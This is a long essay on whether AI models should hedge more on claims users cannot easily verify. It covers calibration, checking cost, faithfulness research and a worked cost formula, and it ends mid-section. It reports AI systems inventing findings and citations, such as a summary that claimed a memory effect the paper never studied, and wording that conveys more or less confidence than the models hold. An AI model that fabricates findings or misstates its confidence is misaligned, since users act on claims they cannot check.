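# Should AI systems hedge more on claims users cannot easily verify?

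## Confidence, checking cost and hedging

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude express varying degrees of confidence when they answer factual questions. A flat assertion states a claim with no sign of doubt, as in "The bridge opened in 1932." A hedge is any wording that commits the speaker to less, as in "The bridge probably opened in 1932." A hedge usually indicates to the user how likely a claim is to be true. Claims also differ in how hard they are to check, but it is much less obvious whether that should affect the wording.

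In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper Illingworth had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. The summary reported proof that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper describes workshops in which two community groups wrote poems about environmental change, and the researchers analysed the poems to learn what participants knew and thought about it. They did not study memory, and the 27% figure does not appear in the paper. Illingworth caught the invention "only because the paper is mine". If someone else had written the paper, Illingworth could not have known from the summary alone that the finding was invented.

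Checking cost is the time, money, access and skill a particular user needs to find out whether a claim is true. The same sentence had a checking cost of roughly zero for Illingworth, but a stranger who could get the paper and follow it would need at least the two minutes Illingworth allows for opening a source and checking a figure, or ten to read around it. Checking cost therefore depends on both the claim and the user, and "a hard-to-check claim" is shorthand for one that is hard for this user to check.

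Naddaf and Quill's *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a feature in *Nature*, opens with a similar case. Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a paper in a dental journal had cited his work, but he did not recognise the work it cited. A dentist reading the same reference list would have had no reason to question that entry.

### Confidence, calibration, stakes and catch rate

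Confidence is the probability a model gives, whether stated or implicit, to a claim being true. When the model doesn't state it, researchers have to infer it. *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) describes the usual methods: prompting the model for an estimate, asking it the same question many times to see how far the answers agree, or training the model (or a small add-on that reads its internal states) to predict whether it will be right.

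Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A model is calibrated if P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every value of p. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, gives the example that answers with a confidence of 0.45 should be right 45 times in 100. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of claims, not of a single claim. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still not help users tell which statements are true, for example if half of the statements are true and the model gives every one 50% confidence.

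A model may have a useful signal of when it is wrong but fail to express it in its wording. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of questions about MRI physics and scanner operation, examined 5,460 free-text answers from four models and found that hedging language predicted wrong answers no better than chance. A reader therefore could not have used the hedges to pick out the errors. The result does not show whether the models lacked a useful signal of when they were wrong or had one that their wording did not reflect.

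Stakes are the loss a user suffers by acting on a false claim. The catch rate is the chance that a user notices an error before acting on it. When users miss errors, the result is overreliance, which means accepting or acting on AI output that is wrong. A claim can be easy to check and still have a low catch rate. A quotation, for example, can usually be checked by looking in the source or writing to the person quoted. Yet Fortune (2026) reports that Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* was published with more than half a dozen misattributed or invented quotes, apparently produced by AI tools that he had acknowledged using. Prominent journalists had supplied blurbs for the book before the *New York Times* found the errors.

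The simulated user in *PA-User* (2026) has a limited budget of effort. Checking an item uses c₀ + c₁d of that budget, where d is how hard the item is to judge, on a scale from 0 to 1. If less than that remains, the user skips the check and only glances at the item, which catches only obvious failures. The catch rate therefore depends on how much effort the check takes, how much of the budget earlier checks have used, and how obvious the error is. These are assumptions of the simulation, and how often real people check would have to be measured.

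Four claims show how the terms differ. In this hypothetical example, a tenant uploads a lease and asks a chatbot about the flat. The percentages are made up.

| Claim | Model's confidence | What the tenant must do to check |
|---|---|---|
| "Your lease ends on 31 August." | 95% | Look at the first page |
| "The letting agency opens on Saturdays." | 60% | Look at the agency's website |
| "A court would not enforce the ban on subletting in clause 14." | 95% | Pay a lawyer and wait a few days |
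| "The last tenant left because of the damp." | 60% | Trace the last tenant and ask |

Confidence and checking cost vary independently here, and stakes need not follow either. A mistake about the end date could cost a month's rent, although the date is the easiest thing in the table to look up, while a mistake about the last tenant's reasons may cost nothing. The chance of catching an error depends on the person. A tenant who signed last week might remember the date and spot the error without opening the lease, while another might never turn to the first page. Nobody can judge calibration from the table, because that would require checking whether about 95% of a great many claims made at 95% confidence were true.

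### What checking involves

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, says that to verify a scientific paper, a reader has to identify the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover the author's unstated assumptions, test whether the evidence supports the claims, judge the methods, and keep track of the limitations. A shorter list is enough for everyday claims: finding the evidence, getting access to it, understanding it, and judging whether it supports the claim. Access is added here because Ma does not count it separately.

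Finding the evidence can be most of the work of checking a claim, especially when there is none. Retraction Watch (2026) describes a clinician at an English hospital who could not locate two references from a paper on bowel surgery and asked the librarian, Jessica Waite, for help. Waite went to the journal issues where the articles should have been, found completely different articles, and concluded that the references were not real. It took two people, one of them a professional at finding references, to do a check that would have taken moments if the references had been real. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), which measures how much it costs to fact-check AI-generated misinformation, web searches made up about two-thirds of an AI agent's bill. With the cheapest generators, an article cost about 0.1 cents to write and more than 20 cents to check. For a person, reading and understanding probably take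 a larger share of the work, because the agent reads quickly and is charged for each search.

Lack of access is a separate obstacle. A user may know exactly where the evidence is but be unable to see it because it is behind a paywall, in somebody else's medical file or in a company's internal email. More time or skill does not help much with that.

Users differ most in how much they understand. The tenant can find the housing statute in a minute and still not understand clause 14. People make up for this by relying on others' knowledge. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a study of the hidden work of using AI, lists asking local experts among the ways people protect themselves, along with comparing trusted sources and consulting several models. Each of these takes time and attention.

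The last step, judging whether the source supports the claim, remains even when the user has a readable source open. Illingworth reports that invented references have mostly stopped appearing, and that the usual problem now is a summary that overstates a real source, for instance by reporting a correlation as a cause. To catch this, the user has to compare the summary's wording closely with the source's. The explanation given with an answer can make this easier if it is good, or harder if it is merely fluent. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a way to measure error verifiability, which is how well the justification given with an answer lets a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

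The total effort of checking is higher still because, as Ma points out, each verifier has to repeat the work unless an earlier result reaches them. Often it does not. Ross, in *AI summary 'trashed author's work' and took weeks to be corrected*, quotes a bushfire researcher who found mistakes in an AI summary of his paper and told the journal. Its editorial department never replied, and the summary stayed wrong for as long as it was online.

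The length of a document also affects how much checking it needs. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how many claims a reader must check before trusting a whole document. Suppose a document is equally likely to contain no false claims or two, and the reader checks some claims at random and finds nothing wrong. If the document has ten claims and the reader checks five, both false ones would escape about 22% of the time, so the chance that the document is clean is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.22), or about 82%. If it has 80 claims, the reader has to check 40 to reach 80%. Each claim is no harder to check, but the reader has to search more of them for the same two errors.

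### Forms a hedge can take

A model that is unsure of a claim has several ways to commit itself to less. OpenAI (2025), in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave), used a question about how many species of megafauna died out in the last Ice Age. The flat answer would be "127 species." Hedged, it could become:

- a number: "There is a 60% chance that it was 127."
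- a word: "It was probably 127."
- a less specific claim: "It was over 100."
- the basis of the claim: "One published count gives 127."
- no answer: "I don't know how many."

Words express probability imprecisely. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Percentages seem more precise, but speakers round them, and "65%" often means "about 65%". In its 2025 text, OpenAI told models to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asked for them, and to use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" instead. People also hedge to be polite, to defer to a boss or to protect themselves from blame, so a listener cannot always tell whether "it might be" expresses a probability at all.

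Making a claim less specific differs from adding "probably" because it replaces the claim with another one. A model that assigns 60% probability to "127" and 95% to "over 100" can give the second answer without a hedge and without overstating its confidence. However, the user learns less from that answer.

Naming the basis for a claim differs from other hedges because it can also make the claim easier to check. If the basis is an identified source meant to support the claim, this is attribution. Attribution shifts some of the commitment from the speaker to the source, and it reduces the work of finding where to look, which is the first part of checking. "If my calculations are correct" reduces the speaker's commitment in much the same way but doesn't give the user a source to consult.

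A model can be useful even when it declines to answer. If a user asks for the MD5 hash of "gremlin" (a hash is a fixed-length string of characters that a program computes from a text), a model following OpenAI's guidance would say it is unsure and recommend the standard tool for computing it. OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, hedging makes a right answer less valuable, so a policy of hedging everything would make every right answer less valuable.

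### The question

With confidence and stakes held fixed, should wording grow more cautious as checking cost rises?

The assertion threshold is the lowest confidence at which a model should state a claim flatly, and its formula can be derived from the stakes and the catch rate. Suppose the chatbot is 95% confident of both claims in the tenant example, and a mistake about either would cost the same sum. If the threshold is 90% for both claims, the chatbot should state both flatly. If the threshold is higher for claims that are harder to check, say 97% for the court and still 90% for the date, the chatbot should state the date flatly and hedge about the court, although it is equally sure of both.

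A comparison of hedging on easy-to-check and hard-to-check claims needs to hold both stakes and confidence fixed. People hedge more when the consequences are serious, according to research that Ulmer and colleagues review, so if the stakes vary, an effect of stakes could be mistaken for an effect of how hard a claim is to check. Differences in confidence could mislead in the same way. The 2025 Model Spec had an example, headed as a request for hard-to-verify information, about why one company wanted to buy another. The approved answer cited reports, used "might" for its own guesses and noted that neither company had confirmed anything. The claim was hard to check, but the model also had poor grounds for confidence, so the example cannot show which of the two called for the caution.

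The accompanying rule named the degree of uncertainty and the impact of a wrong answer as factors to consider, but not checking cost. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, and on October 29, 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the new text as asking models to be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has. Read strictly, that wording leaves no room for checking cost.

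There are three main views. The first is that hedges should reflect only the model's confidence, so two claims at 95% get the same wording however hard they are to check. The second is that models should hedge more on claims that are harder to check, because users are less likely to catch mistakes in them. The third is that the model should keep the strength of its wording the same and make the claim easier to check instead.

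## The case for letting hedges report confidence alone

The argument for letting only confidence affect the wording is that readers see only the words "I think" or "probably" and have to infer a probability from them before deciding what to do. They can do this if a model uses "I think" at roughly the same level of confidence each time. If the model also uses it for claims that it is surer of but that readers would struggle to check, they cannot tell which reason produced the hedge.

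### What a mixed signal costs

Suppose the tenant is moving out and could dispute two charges of £100 each. The chatbot is 90% confident, and calibrated, about two claims. One is that the lease makes the landlord pay for cleaning, which the tenant could confirm by reading a clause. The other is that the administration fee is unlawful, which only a lawyer could confirm. Winning a dispute saves £100 and losing one costs £400, so with a probability p of winning, a dispute is worthwhile when

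100p > 400(1 − p), or p > 80%.

The chatbot states the first claim flatly but hedges the second because it is hard to check, writing, "I think the administration fee is unlawful." The tenant takes "I think" to mean about 70%, disputes the cleaning charge and pays the fee. This is a mistake, because at 90%, disputing the fee was worth 0.9 × £100 − 0.1 × £400 = £50 on average. The tenant's reading of the phrase is plausible. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, pooled ratings from earlier psychological research in which people put "I think" at 63% on average.

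Experience with the chatbot would help only a little. Suppose half of its "I think" claims have a 70% chance of being right, and the other half have a 90% chance but are hard to check. A user who tracked the results would learn that "I think" claims are right 80% of the time. A user who needs 75% confidence before acting would then act on all of them, including those with only a 70% chance of being right. One who needs 85% would act on none, and would miss the claims with a 90% chance.

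A user who knew the policy and could tell which claims were hard to check could undo the adjustment and read the second "I think" as 90%. The extra caution would then change nothing, unless it also prompted the user to check the claim.

Hedging more on claims that are hard to check can also count that difficulty twice. A sensible tenant already wants better odds before acting on advice they cannot check, because they are unlikely to catch a mistake in time. Say they want 85% instead of 80%. The claim about the fee passes at 90%, but fails if the chatbot has already marked it down to 70% for the same reason. The tenant is also better placed to make the adjustment, since they know whether they have a housing lawyer in the family and the chatbot usually does not. All this assumes that listeners discount what they cannot check, rather than believing any fluent sentence.

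### Reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists, too, should report only their confidence and leave others to weigh the consequences of error. Richard Rudner and others held that scientists have to consider how serious a mistake would be whenever they accept a hypothesis. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that this matters to any such decision, and concluded that scientists should therefore report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses.

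His main example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus. A physician wants to know whether to inoculate a child, and a veterinarian has the same question about a pet monkey. The evidence gives the hypothesis one probability, which might be high enough for the monkey and too low for the child. The hypothesis doesn't specify what the vaccine is for, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects it cannot serve both. Always using the strictest standard would be too strict for everyone with less to lose, and the veterinarian would throw away usable vaccine. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the physician and the veterinarian can each decide whether to use the vaccine.

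How hard a claim is to check similarly varies between users. The claim about the administration fee is hard for the tenant to check but easy for a housing lawyer, and both may read it if the tenant pastes the answer into a forum. If the chatbot weakens its wording to suit the tenant, it misleads the lawyer about how confident it is.

However, Jeffrey also allowed for another solution, in which the scientist makes a separate decision for each use. A laboratory that publishes for the whole world can hardly do that, but a chatbot discussing one lease with one tenant often can, at least if the tenant has explained what they plan to do. The argument is therefore strongest for text with many or unknown readers, and much weaker for a private conversation.

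Jeffrey admitted that his position had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and it looks nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a degree of confirmation. Rudner had objected that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey denied that scientists should accept even that kind of hypothesis, but he considered the objection one of the weightiest. For a chatbot, part of the difficulty becomes the empirical question of whether the model has a stable confidence to report and whether its wording matches that confidence.

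In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz defended a version of the position that doesn't need exact probabilities. His opponents held that scientists who advise governments cannot avoid moral or political judgements, because they must decide when uncertain evidence is good enough. Betz answered that scientists can hedge a finding until it is beyond reasonable doubt. They can give a range instead of a figure, or an order of magnitude instead of a range, or make the finding conditional on an assumption. Policymakers then apply their own tolerance for risk. A chatbot does something similar when it says there are "over 100" species instead of "127".

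Betz's model case was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a published reply, argues that the panel still needs to "translate" its claims and that the original criticism still applies to it. Somebody also has to decide how much doubt is reasonable, and a claim weak enough to satisfy every reader may be too vague to help most of them. So hedging probably does not remove every value judgement, but it could still remove the one at issue here, how much to allow for a user's difficulty in checking.

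### Separate scales for separate things

The IPCC gives its authors two scales for expressing uncertainty. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. The likelihood scale ties words to probabilities, so "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

US intelligence analysts work under a similar rule. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), sets out seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Analysts may also give a confidence level, based on their reasoning and the quantity and quality of their sources, but the directive prohibits putting it in the same sentence as a likelihood, to avoid confusion.

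According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, the flawed analysis that preceded the invasion, was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence products properly express uncertainty, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

Both institutions use "confidence" for the strength of the evidence. A model's confidence in a claim is closer to their "likelihood". Neither scale covers how hard a claim is for a reader to check, but this could be stated separately in the same way. The chatbot could write, "There is about a 90% chance that the fee is unlawful. You would need a lawyer to confirm this." The tenant then gets both facts without having to work out which one a hedge refers to.

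These are precedents for the method, but they don't show that readers understand the scales. The ratings that Duan and colleagues pooled, an average of 336 for each of 115 phrases, allow a rough test of that.

| Phrase | ODNI range | IPCC range | Average rating by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95–99% | not a standard term | 92% |
| very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% | 85% |
| likely | 55–80% | 66–100% | 65.5% |

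Going by these averages, people who had never seen the official definitions would take "almost certain" to mean a lower probability than an intelligence analyst does, and "very likely" to mean a lower probability than a climate scientist does. The two institutions' scales also differ, so an event with an 85% chance is "very likely" on one and only "likely" on the other. Averages also hide differences between readers. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) built a dataset of expressions of confidence in seven languages. They argue that people's understanding of hedges varies between languages and is too fuzzy for a single number to capture.

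A model could give a percentage beside each hedge, although OpenAI's 2025 guidance discouraged this. Without numbers or a shared scale, readers can't tell exactly how confident the model is, even if its hedges reflect only confidence. It would be harder still if the same words also reflected how hard a claim is to check.

### Whether models' words track their confidence

The first view also depends on models being able to match their wording to their confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, devised a measure of this that several later studies use or adapt. It compares two numbers between 0 and 1 for each claim in an answer. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only by the wording. Intrinsic confidence is how consistently the model answers: the researchers ask the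 question 20 more times and count the share of answers that do not contradict the claim. The score for an answer is then

faithfulness = 1 − the average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence| over its claims.

Suppose a model gives someone's birth year as 1958, and 12 of the 20 further answers agree. Its intrinsic confidence is 0.6. Stating "1958" without a hedge has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.6, while a hedge that readers take to mean 60% scores 1. To compare models, the researchers average the scores so that every level of confidence counts equally. A model that never hedges averages 0.5, because its score for each claim equals its confidence in that claim.

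The GPT and Gemini models of the time did little better than that. They scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, and at best 0.70 with a prompt that asked for hedging. Those prompts produced hedges, but the hedges were only weakly related to how consistently the model answered.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, turn this measure into a goal for developers. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a suitably hedged error does not count as one. Models could instead decline to answer when they might be wrong, but they would lose right answers too, because their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones imperfectly. In the research they review, a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 70% to 85% of the time. In their simulation, a model that was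 wrong 25% of the time had to withhold 52% of its right answers to get its error rate down to 5%. It could still give those answers if it hedged instead.

They think this goal is feasible because matching a model's words to its internal state doesn't require determining whether the claim is true. But a model that flatly states the same wrong answer every time is still perfectly faithful. They call such errors "honest mistakes". A faithful hedge may therefore be poorly calibrated, and the tenant in the example needs a calibrated one.

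The same paper argues that honest communication of uncertainty becomes a safety requirement as models' outputs become harder for users to verify. That is a reason to make hedges on hard-to-check claims more accurate, not more cautious than the model's confidence warrants. The paper also warns that a model might learn a shortcut, such as always hedging when a question mentions something rare, without detecting its own uncertainty. Facts about rare things are often hard to look up, so training a model to hedge more on hard-to-check claims could teach it that shortcut.

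Asking models to state their confidence has not worked well either. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 10. On multiple-choice and similar tasks, they compared each rating with the model's internal probability for that answer. The question-by-question correlation averaged 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was larger in models trained to follow instructions (0.287) than in the versions without that training (0.191). The internal probabilities are imperfect too, so a low correlation alone does not show that the stated ratings are the worse guide.

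*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' stated confidence, behaviour and internal states. Stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.086 with the other two, which agreed moderately with each other in most cases. So models do seem to have an underlying confidence they could report, but their statements mostly don't reflect it.

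*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In four models, stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. The same was true of four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If this explanation is correct, "I'm 90% sure" is closer to "I'm ready to go with this" than to a probability. This is awkward for anyone who wants chatbots to follow Jeffrey's advice. Terranova and colleagues report another awkward result. On multiple-choice questions, the numbers models stated were the worst calibrated of the signals tested, worse even than hedging words.

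Users might still cope if each model hedged consistently, for example by always writing "perhaps" when it was 90% confident. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* by calculating the average intrinsic confidence behind each hedge for 13 models on 11 datasets. For GPT-5, the averages from one dataset missed its confidence on new questions from the same dataset by 0.11, and on questions from other datasets by 0.26. Most models seemed to rank their hedges from weak to strong in a fairly stable order, but much of that stability came from counting "no hedge" as an option. Without unhedged sentences, the rank correlation across datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. These models could roughly separate hedged from unhedged claims, but were much worse at distinguishing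 one hedge from another.

A model can also use hedging phrases very differently from how human readers understand them. Duan and colleagues calculated the probability for each phrase that best fitted whether GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions were right. "Very likely" came out at 36%, against 85% in the human ratings, and "almost certain" at 68%, against 92%. "I think" was 71%, so it accompanied better answers than "very likely", the reverse of what a reader would assume. These values describe how GPT-4o used the phrases on one dataset, not how it interprets them when reading. Some may be unreliable, since the value for "likely" was exactly zero.

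Researchers have not settled which measure of a model's internal confidence a hedge should match. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, estimated confidence in three ways from the same reasoning. On a set of very hard expert questions, the model QwQ-32B had an average confidence in its reasoning steps of 0.82 by a method that uses its internal states, 0.61 by the probabilities of the words it chose, and 0.70 by repeated sampling. A hedge that matched one of these estimates would not match the other two. Training models to reason did not by itself make their wording match their confidence more closely.

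Models' unreliable use of hedges does not favour hedging more on hard-to-check claims over letting hedges report confidence alone. A model that cannot reliably use "I think" for 70% confidence will not do better if the phrase must also cover hard-to-check claims it holds with 90% confidence. The unreliability does weaken the objection that hedging more on such claims would spoil a clear signal, because hedges are not a clear signal now.

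Better prompts can bring the confidence a model expresses somewhat closer to its accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) told GPT-5-mini to hedge when it was unsure. On a set of difficult factual questions, the average gap between the confidence its wording conveyed and its accuracy fell from 0.48 to 0.34, which is still large.

Training has done more to match models' hedges to their confidence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to give confidence scores that matched the consistency of their answers, and had another model turn those scores into hedges. On a revised version of the 2024 faithfulness score, which is not comparable with the original, the small models' results rose from 0.60 and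 0.54 to 0.82 and 0.83. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much larger, scored 0.61 and 0.70 even with prompts designed to help. The small models had trained on a single set of trivia questions, yet the gains held across ten datasets, including mathematics. But the training target was consistency, so this method would not teach a model to hedge an error that it repeats every time.

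## The case for hedging more when a claim is hard to check

Models are almost never completely certain of a factual claim, but readers don't want "almost certainly" in every sentence. So even for a model whose hedges match its confidence perfectly, someone has to choose an assertion threshold, the confidence level above which the model stops hedging. If hedges depend only on confidence, one threshold can apply to every claim. The case for hedging more on hard-to-check claims is that a mistake does more damage when the user is unlikely to notice it, so the threshold for those claims should be higher.

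### Deriving the assertion threshold

The threshold comes from comparing what a flat claim and a hedged claim would each cost the user on average. The comparison needs five quantities:

- p, the model's confidence, assumed here to be calibrated
- r, the catch rate
- L, the loss from acting on an error
- H, the cost of hedging
- d, the share of the uncaught loss that a hedge prevents

A flat claim does harm only if it is false and the user fails to notice in time, so its expected cost is (1 − p)(1 − r)L. A hedge prevents a share d of that loss but adds H, so a hedged claim costs (1 − d)(1 − p)(1 − r)L + H. The flat claim is cheaper when H is greater than d(1 − p)(1 − r)L, which rearranges to

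p > 1 − H / (d(1 − r)L).

The right-hand side is the assertion threshold. To illustrate with made-up numbers, take two of the tenant's claims, that the lease ends on 31 August and that a court would not enforce the ban on subletting. Suppose that acting on either claim would cost £100 if it were false, that a hedge is as bad as losing £2, and that a hedge prevents half of the loss from mistakes the tenant doesn't catch. The tenant would catch 90% of mistakes about the date and 10% of mistakes about the court. The chatbot is 95% confident of both claims.

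| Claim | Catch rate | Assertion threshold | Expected cost if flat | Expected cost if hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lease ends on 31 August | 0.9 | 0.60 | £0.50 | £2.25 |
| A court would not enforce the ban | 0.1 | about 0.96 | £4.50 | £4.25 |

The chatbot should therefore hedge only about the court. That hedge saves 25p, because 95% confidence is only slightly below the threshold. At 80% confidence, it would save £7.

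The catch rate and the stakes enter the formula only through the product (1 − r)L, the user's expected loss if the claim is false. Cutting the catch rate from 0.9 to 0.1 multiplies that product by nine, as does raising the stakes from £100 to £900. So anyone who thinks a model should be more careful when a mistake would cost £900 needs a reason not to be equally careful when a £100 mistake is nine times as likely to go uncaught. This is probably the best argument for hedging more on hard-to-check claims.

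H is hard to estimate. It includes the user's time and patience, and the value of right answers that the user ignores because of the hedge. OpenAI evidently considers some caveats a nuisance, since the 3 March 2026 entry in its *Model Release Notes* lists fewer unnecessary caveats among the improvements in GPT-5.3 Instant. H should also include the harm from a mixed signal, which affects users on other claims too. Raising H from £2 to £5 would lower the threshold for the claim about the court to about 0.89, and at 95% confidence the chatbot should then state the claim without a hedge.

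Counting the harm from a hedge only when the claim is true might be more realistic, since a user who ignores a false claim loses nothing. The threshold then becomes d(1 − r)L / (d(1 − r)L + H), which is about 0.71 for the date and still about 0.96 for the court, so the gap narrows but remains.

The low threshold for the date is harder to accept. By the original formula, the chatbot could state the date flatly when it was only 65% confident. Most readers would expect a flat statement to be much more reliable than that, and would have good reason to complain if a third of such statements were wrong. The derivation counts only the losses from acting on errors and gives no weight to honesty for its own sake. A developer could fix this by setting a minimum threshold of, say, 90% and raising it for claims that users are less likely to check successfully.

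The formula also uses the catch rate, not the effort of checking. The argument works only if people catch far fewer errors in hard-to-check claims, but people may skip even a ten-second check. If the tenant would catch half of the errors about the date and 30% of those about the court, the thresholds would be 0.92 and 0.94. The two claims would then get the same wording at almost every level of confidence, so a separate policy for hard-to-check claims would hardly be worth having.

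### When the user can do little with a hedge

A hedge prevents a loss only if it changes what the user does. If a chatbot tells a tenant that their lease "probably" ends on 31 August, the tenant can check the first page of the lease. But the tenant would need a lawyer to find out more about a claim that a court "probably" would not enforce the subletting ban, and may not be able to afford one. The tenant might ignore the hedge and sublet the flat anyway.

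In the formula, this means that d is smaller for the hard-to-check claim. If the hedge about the court prevents only 10% of the uncaught loss, instead of 50%, the threshold is

1 − 2 / (0.1 × 0.9 × 100) ≈ 0.78.

At 95% confidence the chatbot should now state the claim flatly, because hedging would cost £6.05 on average and a flat assertion £4.50. If d is below about 0.056, the threshold for the court claim drops below 0.60, the threshold for the date, so the chatbot should hedge *more* on the claim that is easy to check. If d is below about 0.022, hedging about the court is never worth £2, however unsure the chatbot is.

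This is a serious objection because the same obstacle can lower both r and d. A tenant who cannot understand housing law is unlikely to notice a mistake unprompted or to find it after a warning.

With equal stakes and equal hedging costs, the hard-to-check claim has the higher threshold only if

d(hard) × (1 − r(hard)) > d(easy) × (1 − r(easy)).

If users catch 10% of errors in hard-to-check claims and 90% in easy ones, a hedge on the hard claim has to be only a ninth as effective as one on the easy claim, which seems achievable. If they catch 30% and 50%, it has to be about 71% as effective, which is much less likely if the user has no way of checking. So the objection is weak if people catch nearly all the errors they easily could, and strong if they miss many of those too.

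Users who cannot check a claim may still be able to protect themselves. A tenant who wants to sublet could ask the landlord for permission, sublet for one month instead of a year, or set money aside for a dispute. A patient who reads that two medicines are "probably" safe together can wait until the pharmacy opens. The hedge is useful in these cases because the user has an easy, safe alternative and can take it without finding out whether the claim is true. It is much less useful to somebody who has to choose now between two options that are equally hard to reverse.

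Users who already allow for the difficulty of checking will also benefit less from the extra hedge. If the tenant never sublets based on a chatbot's legal advice, the hedge prevents no loss. A better rule might therefore be to hedge more when a claim is hard to check *and* the user could do something safer if they knew there was doubt. This rule would be harder to follow, because the model would have to estimate the user's alternatives as well as the catch rate.

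### Inductive risk

Richard Rudner, whose position Jeffrey was answering, argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the evidence needed to accept a claim depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. In Rudner's view, people should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of error in such decisions inductive risk.

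Rudner's two examples also differ in how easily the user can notice the mistake. Somebody putting on a belt will probably notice a broken buckle, while a patient has no means of noticing the toxic ingredient before swallowing it. Rudner's argument was about how serious the mistake would be, but a mistake that somebody corrects in time is usually not very serious. His position therefore seems easy to extend to a higher threshold for claims whose errors go unnoticed.

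A chatbot that answers in ordinary sentences usually doesn't take Jeffrey's option of reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others. It writes "The fee is unlawful" or "The fee is probably unlawful", and some level of confidence has to separate the two. Setting that level is the kind of decision Rudner described, even if the developer sets one level for all claims instead of deciding case by case.

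Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), pointing out that scientists make risky choices long before they accept or reject a hypothesis. One example was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists judged which slides of the rats' livers contained tumours, and different experts who later re-examined the slides came to different totals. Counting borderline slides as tumours risks making dioxin look more dangerous than it is, which could lead to needlessly strict regulation, while leaving them out risks making it look safer than it is, which could harm the public. Douglas argued that scientists should consider these consequences when they choose how to handle borderline cases.

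This weakens Jeffrey's reply, because any probability calculated from the tumour counts already depends on how somebody handled the borderline slides. Readers of the published study can't easily check those decisions, because they see only the totals and would need the slides and a pathologist's training to question them. Similarly, when the chatbot is 95% confident about the subletting ban, it may have had to judge which court cases resemble the tenant's, but the tenant sees only the conclusion.

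However, inductive risk is a reason to want stronger evidence, and a model that lacks it can look for more instead of hedging. OpenAI (2025) told models that, if they lacked sufficient confidence, they should use a tool to gather more information, hedge the answer, or explain that they could not give a confident one. If the tenant's chatbot searched for recent cases and its confidence rose from 95% to 97%, it would pass the 0.96 threshold and could state the claim about the court without a hedge. A higher threshold for hard-to-check claims could therefore lead to better-researched answers as well as more cautious ones, if the model has somewhere to search.

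### Relying on someone else's word

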